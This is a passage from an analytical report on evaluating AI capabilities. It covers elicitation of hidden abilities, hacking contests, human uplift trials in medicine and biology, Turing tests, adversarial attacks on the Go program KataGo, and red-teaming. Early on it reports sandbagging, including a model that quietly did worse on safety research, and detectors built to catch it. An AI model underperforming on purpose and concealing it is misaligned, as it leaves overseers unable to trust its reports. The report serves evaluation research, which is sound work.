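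It is also unclear how well locked models represent naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some small models from the start of their training, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model may also hold back without being trained to. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

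Reading a model's internal activity might catch such cases. Taylor and colleagues used a detector trained to recognise dishonesty, and it correctly gave high readings for one of the locked models. But it also gave high readings for other models, which the red team had taught to overuse double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors of this kind vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception. For now, training on good demonstrations has a better record, at least for recovering the ability.

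### Opening elicitation to outsiders

A single team may overlook a method that another would try right away. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, therefore invited outsiders to bring AI agents to two hacking competitions in March 2025. Competitors had to find a hidden string of text by breaking a code or exploiting a software flaw. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade report the results.

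The first competition had 20 challenges and a prize fund of $7,500. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI agent placed 20th among 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

This shows how far one team's estimate can fall short, but it is weaker evidence about the value of expertise, because the challenges were too easy to separate entrants with very different preparation. One team had spent about 500 hours on its harness and another 17, and both solved 19 challenges. Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, also solved 19 after Palisade gave it a prompt for this kind of contest.

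The second competition was harder and had 62 challenges. The agent with the 500-hour harness solved 20, and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine, which Palisade's harness was not designed to handle. Anyone who had seen only Palisade's result would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do. But the contest ranked complete agents, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the harness alone.

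Contest results also depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for hacking, and none accepted, although another company entered uninvited. Only two AI teams took part in the second competition. The best result from an open contest is still a lower bound on what a model can do, and people with the strongest methods may have good reasons to keep them private.

### What published studies leave out

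Readers of most academic evaluations can't tell how close the researchers came to the best the model can do. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, Gringras and Salahshoor checked which test settings were disclosed in the papers they could obtain in full. Papers disclosed the prompting strategy most often, at 71.9%. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model was given any during testing. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied, although the share was 3.0% among papers from 2026.

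The models were often out of date as well. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give the date of testing, so the audit usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The models clearly lagged, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed testing date.

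Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, only 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a programming test on which nine downgrades take a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. They measured only three of the nine downgrades on that test, and each of those also switched to an older model, so the example doesn't show how much weaker elicitation alone would lower the score.

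In the audit, papers concluding that AI can't do something had not tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions. The audit therefore doesn't support the idea that weak testing explains the many negative papers. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with better elicitation.

Better records would at least let others repeat the search. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. AISI has its researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones. Readers need both kinds of report to know how many prompts were tried before the final one.

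### When to stop searching

A failed search for a working prompt can show that such prompts are rare among the kind the evaluator tried, but it cannot prove that the model lacks the capability, because an untried prompt might reveal it. If 300 prompts drawn at random from a large collection all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the collection would work.

That may not be rare enough. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 works. An evaluator who tries 300 will find none that work 74% of the time, while attackers who try 5,000 between them will find at least one more than 99% of the time. Attackers may also try kinds of prompts that the evaluator never thought of, which the calculation doesn't cover.

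Stopping rules are therefore practical judgments about when further work is unlikely to change the answer. METR lets evaluators stop once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development tasks and made enough progress on the other major types of failure. They must have either dealt with all of these or fixed the five most important and seen new ones appear. They then run the held-out tasks and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to disprove this.

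AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" for computing, where evaluators would raise the budget until the model stopped solving harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound. If the score levels off, that is better evidence of a ceiling, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on the number of turns, or poor handling of a long conversation, can also flatten the curve. An evaluator would have to change the harness and check that the curve stays flat.

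METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which would give some idea of how often the team misses an ability that is present. Suppose the team gives a new model a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, then searches for the ability and doesn't find it. If the team had previously recovered the hidden ability in 95% of comparable locked models, that chance would fall to about 5%. With a recovery rate of only 60%, it would still be about 29%. Both figures would be too low if the new model's ability were harder to recover than those in the locked models.

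## What ordinary users get from the same models

Expert elicitation shows how well a model can perform, but most users don't search for the best prompt or build a harness. To learn what these users get, researchers compare three scores. The standalone score is what the model achieves when given the task directly, without human involvement. The assisted score is what people achieve with the model, and the control score is what similar people achieve without it. Uplift is the assisted score minus the control score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies improvement, and people can do worse with a model than without one.

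Three studies from February 2026 seem to conflict. Compared with controls, people with access to models were no better at assessing medical symptoms, several times better at answering biology questions, and about the same at completing a series of tasks in a physical laboratory.

### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were patients. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions worth considering.

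The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios and the same questions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group did significantly better than the model users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, though the paper's abstract says only that the model users did no better than the control group. If the model users named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, those odds imply that the control group did so in at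 most about 48%.

The gap was much smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

The scoring may exaggerate the 60-point gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer answers had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when asked directly, some of the gap comes from their longer answers. The other question allowed only one answer, so this didn't affect its gap of at least 12 points.

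The standalone test was also easier because doctors had written the scenarios, so the model received every important fact, along with some irrelevant ones. The participants had to decide for themselves what to mention.

### How people lost the right answer

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each model named a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
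|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The average success rate fell by about 26 points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation could be due to chance.

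The first drop came partly from missing information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important facts, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

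The models made mistakes too. One recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the most serious example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. The first participant's omission probably mattered, but a doctor would have asked when the headache started.

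The second drop happened when participants saw a relevant condition but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

People without medical training may also find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave the answers of three chatbots clearly different ratings, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The panels were small, but the result is consistent with the poor choices in the larger study.

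### Simulated patients and customers

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have another model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language.

These simulated patients did better than real people, naming relevant conditions 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also failed on different scenarios, which is a bigger problem because an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the course of action, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated scores didn't predict the real ones at all. The simulated patients also varied too little, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model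 and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

Exam questions were no better as a substitute for testing with real users. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

Simulated users may make a model's job easier because they communicate more clearly than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test in which a model normally plays that role. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

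A person might just ask for help with a return, but a simulated customer often opened with a full name, email address and order number. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages, and it was polite about three times as often. People also complained more openly, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

Prompting the simulated customers to act more like people didn't solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models built specially to imitate people had the opposite problem, as the agent did worse with them than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the role-playing instructions, so the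 lower scores weren't more realistic.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. It had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work with a customer-service agent. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reran a simulated experiment with real people and got very different results, partly because people often settled for something good enough.

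Studies with real participants can also be unrealistic. Everyone in the medical and customer-service studies was playing a role, and nobody was ill or out of money. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25, or might panic and describe it worse.

### Novices and difficult biology questions

Models helped much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). People with little or no experience of complex biology worked on eight sets of difficult problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while the others had only the internet.

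Novices were roughly three and a half times as accurate with models as without them, a large improvement from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its uncertainty range, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

The study had few participants. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy worked on six of the eight sets, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the other two sets, usually doing one task each, either with or without models. Alternating cancels out much of the difference in ability between people, but ten people can't represent the public. Some participants, though new to biology, also had experience testing models and writing prompts.

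Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. For example, the novices scored 27.7% on a virology test, against 22.2% for the experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison doesn't show which group would score higher under equal conditions.

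The models alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%, so novices could have roughly doubled their score by copying the models' answers. Participants generally deferred to the models, but most (83.1%) also tried to verify what the models told them. Those who deferred more tended to do better, and the researchers think that relying too little on the models may explain part of the gap. However, deferring is only a good strategy when the model knows more than the user, and a user who needs help may not know whether it does.

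On Humanity's Last Exam, the assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But they stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found questions from it online, so the result is weak evidence that novices added something the models lacked.

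### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help novices do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without technical guidance, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

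The main outcome was whether participants completed three core laboratory tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or about 31 and 14 successes. There were only four with models and five without, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The interval includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the researchers had planned for.

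Measures of partial progress looked better for the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also completed this task about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

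That benefit was limited partly by how people used the models. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though judging whether cells are healthy is partly a visual skill. The models' mistakes also limited it. In one task they often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, so although the model group sent its first requests for materials sooner, it was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

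### Why the results are compatible

The three studies gave people different jobs to do with the models and compared them with very different control groups.

| | Bean and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gives the model | A description of an illness | A written problem | Questions and photos from the laboratory |
| What the user does with the reply | Chooses among suggestions | Submits an answer | Carries out a procedure by hand |
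| Control score | At most about 48% | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Assisted score | Below 34.5% | Just over 17% | 5.2% |

Uplift depends heavily on how well people do without the model. The medical scenarios involved common conditions, which the NHS website explains well. The biology questions were difficult even for experts, so a search engine helped much less. Zhang and colleagues' own results include a similar contrast. In a long virology task, they gave every participant the key scientific paper, and people with models (53.4%) did no better than people without them (58.2%).

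In both the medical study and the biology study, people using the models did much worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, novices with the models scored only about half what the models scored alone. The models still raised scores in the biology study because the control group knew so little, whereas the control group in the medical study already had a good alternative.

The biology questions were also easier to pass on to the model. They came fully written, and users could submit its reply unchanged. A patient has to choose which facts to report, and a laboratory worker has to carry out the model's instructions carefully by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two biology studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The estimates are roughly 3.5 and 1.4 on the same scale.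 The difference between digital and laboratory work could plausibly explain this gap, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and length, and the laboratory estimate is very uncertain.

It also matters who can tell whether an answer is good. Laboratory participants could see some of their mistakes when a procedure failed, and they had unlimited attempts. The imaginary patients had to choose without finding out whether they were right. People may also disagree with the official score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, τ-bench marked some conversations as failures, but customers considered 70.6% of them successful.

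All three studies used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer models might help people more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) later reported a large trial of a pre-release model. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks in four fields, some with the model, some with only a search engine, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The model provided what the researchers called material uplift only in the radiological field, not in biology.

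To meet the strict threshold, the model had to produce statistically significant improvements of at least a tenth of the scale in both new plans and revisions on at least one measure, so smaller benefits could have gone unreported. Experts rated the model's help as expert-level in 69% of the chemistry cases, but the plans didn't improve enough to meet the threshold, which suggests that good instruction doesn't guarantee much better plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so this trial can't settle the question the laboratory study left open.

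### Knowing the subject and knowing how to use AI

Most studies of naive users vary either their knowledge of the subject or their skill with AI, or don't separate the two, so it is hard to say which matters more.

Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee good use of a model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at difficult diagnoses than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The doctors using the model didn't get its full performance, even though they should have been much better than laypeople at describing symptoms and judging suggestions.

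Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise that varied knowledge of the subject while keeping skill with AI high. Each of six biologists was paired with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

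Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. That may be right, but there were only six teams, and generalists would take the top two places one time in five if luck alone decided the order. The result is good evidence against a large advantage for specialists, but they could still have a modest one. The generalists also had doctorates in biology, so the exercise provides no evidence about people who know no biology.

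Every team had an AI expert, so we can't tell whether a generalist working alone with Mythos 5 would have done just as well. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test this.

Anthropic writes that, in its experience, getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and that performance drops quickly when the user steers badly. This evidence is informal, and Anthropic used it to help justify placing Mythos 5 below a higher risk threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background but still couldn't replace rare experts.

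Studies of ordinary users offer limited evidence about the value of skill with AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a brief workshop improved how students managed their use of a model in a science task two days later. The study took place in one school and didn't randomize students individually. In the laboratory trial, earlier experience with language models made no detectable difference to how much the models helped participants with cell culture, and participants who used the models more heavily weren't more successful. But all participants had received four hours of training in using models, which may have evened out the differences, and longer practice might have helped more.

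A test that included every combination of novice and expert, both in the subject and in using AI, would give a clearer answer. For now, the evidence suggests that a good grounding in the subject may be enough when someone else knows how to use the model. There is much less evidence on whether skill with AI can make up for knowing nothing about the subject.

### What the gap says about the model, the interface and the user

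When a model scores 95% alone and people using it score below 35%, the model's failure to ask questions may explain part of the gap. Patients also forget to mention symptoms to doctors, who deal with this by asking questions. Bean and colleagues point out that models advising the public will need similar interviewing skills. A model that can recognise bleeding around the brain from a complete description but doesn't ask when a headache began has the medical knowledge but lacks a skill the job requires. The standalone test did not measure this skill, because the doctors who wrote the scenarios had already supplied the facts.

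This part of the gap counts against the model's general capability. In many jobs, working out what the client's problem is takes as much skill as solving it. The café owner from the first section may not think to mention that two employees can't work together, but a good manager would ask.

Other parts of the gap come from the interface. A chat window lets people start with any question and leaves them to pick the important suggestion out of a long reply. A designer could make the software prompt users for the timing, location and severity of a symptom before the model gives advice, and list the most urgent possibility first. If these changes raised the assisted score with the same model and similar users, the old interface caused that much of the gap. The higher score would measure the model and its harness together, because the designer would have supplied some of the medical knowledge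 about what to ask.

Users account for some of the gap too. One participant in the medical study seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model, and some of the biology novices may have relied on the models too little. If training closes the gap without any change to the model or the interface, then users lacked skill in using AI. But training people simply to trust the model more would be a mistake, because they would also accept its wrong DNA sequences.

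A gap in the other direction, where people with a model beat the model alone, is just as hard to interpret. The people may have corrected the model's errors, but they may also have had more time, a choice of several models or a search engine that the model lacked. An evaluator would have to give the model the same resources before crediting the people with the improvement.

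## Tests with hostile questioners

The patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study left out symptoms by accident, whereas a hostile questioner deliberately looks for whatever will make a system fail, and usually finds something. A single failure of this kind is weak evidence about the system's ability, because a determined questioner can make competent people fail too. To interpret the failure, an evaluator needs to know how much effort it took to produce and how people would have done under the same questioning.

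### Who judges a Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the oldest test of this kind in 1950. In its standard form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be the human, and then decides which one is. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had passed, and added a longer version of the experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The interrogators in the original experiment were 126 UC San Diego students and 158 people recruited online. Jones and Bergen prompted every model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and details of the study in the prompt. In some games the prompt also described the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet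 culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

| Machine | Judged human by students | Judged human by online recruits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |

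Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. In 2025, Jones and Bergen saw little point in separating the model's achievement from the prompt writer's. In the later paper they still credit the models, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. But they accept that the models could not easily work out what would look human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how.

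With small changes, the persona worked on both groups of interrogators, and later for GPT-5, which did not exist when Jones and Bergen chose it. The models therefore needed an expert only for one short text, which anyone could reuse, but the expert did the part of the work that required some insight into other people. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant to exclude machines engineered specifically to pass. On that reading, GPT-4.5's 36% with the plain prompt is the more relevant score, though even that prompt told the model about the test.

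Student judges did better than the online recruits against every machine, by 6 to 21 points. The online recruits could not distinguish Llama without the persona from a human at a statistically significant rate, but the students identified it about three times out of four. Students could ask their fellow students about slang or where to eat on campus, but this probably does not fully explain their advantage, because they were more accurate with nearly every line of questioning. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy.

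These interrogators were only mildly hostile. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts in AI or psychology, reward correct verdicts, or let people practise with feedback, though they suggest all three for future work. So their results can't show how much incentives or expertise would help.

The passing rule is also easier to meet in a small study. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games (42%) against the online recruits' human partners, which counted as no worse than chance. The same rate over 760 games would have been a clear failure. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention, and the interrogators caught it most of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona also met a stricter standard, since interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

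Giving interrogators more time may help them a little. In the longer experiment, online recruits talked for 15 minutes instead of 5. They judged GPT-5 human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, both using the persona, and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, so only Llama and ELIZA can be compared with the shorter games. Both were judged human about ten percentage points less often than in those games. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if more time helps. Some tests allow less time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a game called Human or Not, which gave people two minutes and strict message limits so that it could collect a huge number of verdicts.

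Interrogators seldom tested the machines' intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The judges in a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), relied mostly on language and on questions about selfhood. Different instructions might change what judges ask. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) used AI models as judges, and under revised instructions they looked less for telltale signs and asked more substantive questions.

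A machine can fail a Turing test by being too clever. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a machine that does complicated sums quickly and correctly, which would expose it at once. In the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, simulated typing errors helped programs fool the judges, according to *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. Losing a Turing test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks general capability, and winning a short one against casual judges is not much better evidence that a model is generally capable.

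### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a much harder test. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

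- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve in their place, and those two members choose a third. The committee may appoint experts as judges.

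The interviews are demanding, but there are only three judges. If each judge independently had a 40% chance of being wrong about the computer, it would still meet the first condition 35% of the time. The rules require at least three trials in a session, which would help, but they don't specify how to combine the results.

The bet remains open, with $20,000 at stake. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle it, because their longest conversations lasted 15 minutes. Neither does a 2014 claim that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unconvinced, even though accepting the claim would have helped his side, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

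Forecasters on the website Metaculus favour Kurzweil. They give an 85% chance that a computer will pass the Turing test under the bet's rules before 2030 (Barnett, 2020). They estimate that an AI will pass a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges in May 2029 (Metaculus, 2022).

### Losing at Go to a player that amateurs can beat

A game of Go has a clearer result than a Turing test, where judges can disagree about what they saw. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an opponent by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could also query to predict the copy's replies.

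The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo moved without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker against the patched program.

That attacker exploits a deeper weakness by coaxing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a strength well beyond the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

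Both attackers play Go badly, and human amateurs beat them. They win only by exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other top programs in the same way. The trained attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two of those programs without training against them. People who understood the strategy could therefore apply it to new opponents much better than the attacker that had discovered it.

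KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

| Defence | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written ring positions | None | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | A few per cent at most | 90% |
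| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The percentages can't be compared between rows because the programs looked ahead by different amounts. Looking further ahead clearly helped the second defence. The most successful attacker against it won only 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none removed the weakness. Most of the new attacks still used rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer describes two that look quite different as versions of the ring attack too.

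KataGo's defeats refute the claim that no human can beat it. It still wins against people who are trying to play good Go, so the claim that it plays better than any human in those games stands. But the defeats also undermine the natural explanation for its skill, that it has learned in general how to tell which groups are safe. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo kept missing new versions after training on many examples. This looks like a gap in competence, not just an occasional lapse in performance.

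The gap's practical importance depends on how KataGo is used. A student can still use it to review ordinary games, but someone who offers strangers a cash prize for beating it will lose money.

### Questions written to catch a model out

Researchers have used the same approach to write test questions. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 test of whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, people read a passage and tried to write a statement that a particular model would misjudge. Other people checked the statements the model misjudged. The researchers did this in three rounds, with stronger models in the later ones. Dynabench, a website from the same period, let people write such questions for several other tasks.

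Some newer tests still filter out questions that models can answer, but they check against several models at once. Question writers for Humanity's Last Exam and for BrowseComp, OpenAI's web search test, had to show that leading models of the time failed a question before it could be included.

The usual objection to such tests is that their questions are unrepresentative. Suppose two models each get 90% of ordinary questions right, and their errors are independent. Writers try 1,000 questions on model A and keep the 100 it misses. Model A scores 0% on the resulting test, while model B scores about 90%. The two models are equally good on ordinary questions, but their scores differ this much because the writers selected the questions using only model A's errors.

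The filter also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gives the truly correct answer 95% of the time. It will miss about 49 of the 980 sound questions. It will also be marked wrong on about 19 of the 20 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% of the original set to about 28% of those that survive the filter. Independent checking therefore matters much more for these tests than for ordinary exams.

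The questions are still useful despite both problems. If a model keeps failing on one kind of question, such as those involving dates, the evaluator has found a weakness that a random sample might have taken far longer to reveal. But the score on the finished test doesn't measure how often the model fails in normal use, which requires an ordinary sample of questions. The writers should also record every attempt, including the ones the model answered correctly, so that readers can tell whether 100 errors took 200 attempts or 20,000.

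*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a test for AI judges. Because the conversations are fixed, the results are easy to reproduce, but a judge can't ask follow-up questions when an answer seems suspicious.

### Who attacks, and how hard

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a model to find its failures, usually before release. Companies mostly use it to fix problems. It can also serve as a measurement, but only if the evaluator records who took part and how hard they tried.

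The number of recruits can be misleading. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study collected almost 39,000 attempts from 324 crowdworkers, but about 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts, so the results mostly reflect what those 50 people thought to try.

Crowds and experts are also likely to find different failures. Anyone can notice that a chatbot has become abusive, but it may take a chemist to notice that a fluent answer about chemistry is wrong. A crowd includes people with different languages, jobs and habits, who will ask things that a small team of specialists would not.

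The Go experiments suggest how a trained attacker and a crowd of players can complement each other. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring weakness. Most were presumably trying to play well or to learn, so they had little reason to try strange strategies. A trained attacker found the weakness, and a Go expert worked out how people could use it. Online players then found further versions, which KataGo's developers added to its training.

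Evaluators can't identify good attackers by credentials alone. In Jones and Bergen's study, people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. An evaluator could instead give candidates a practice model with known weaknesses and recruit those who find the most.

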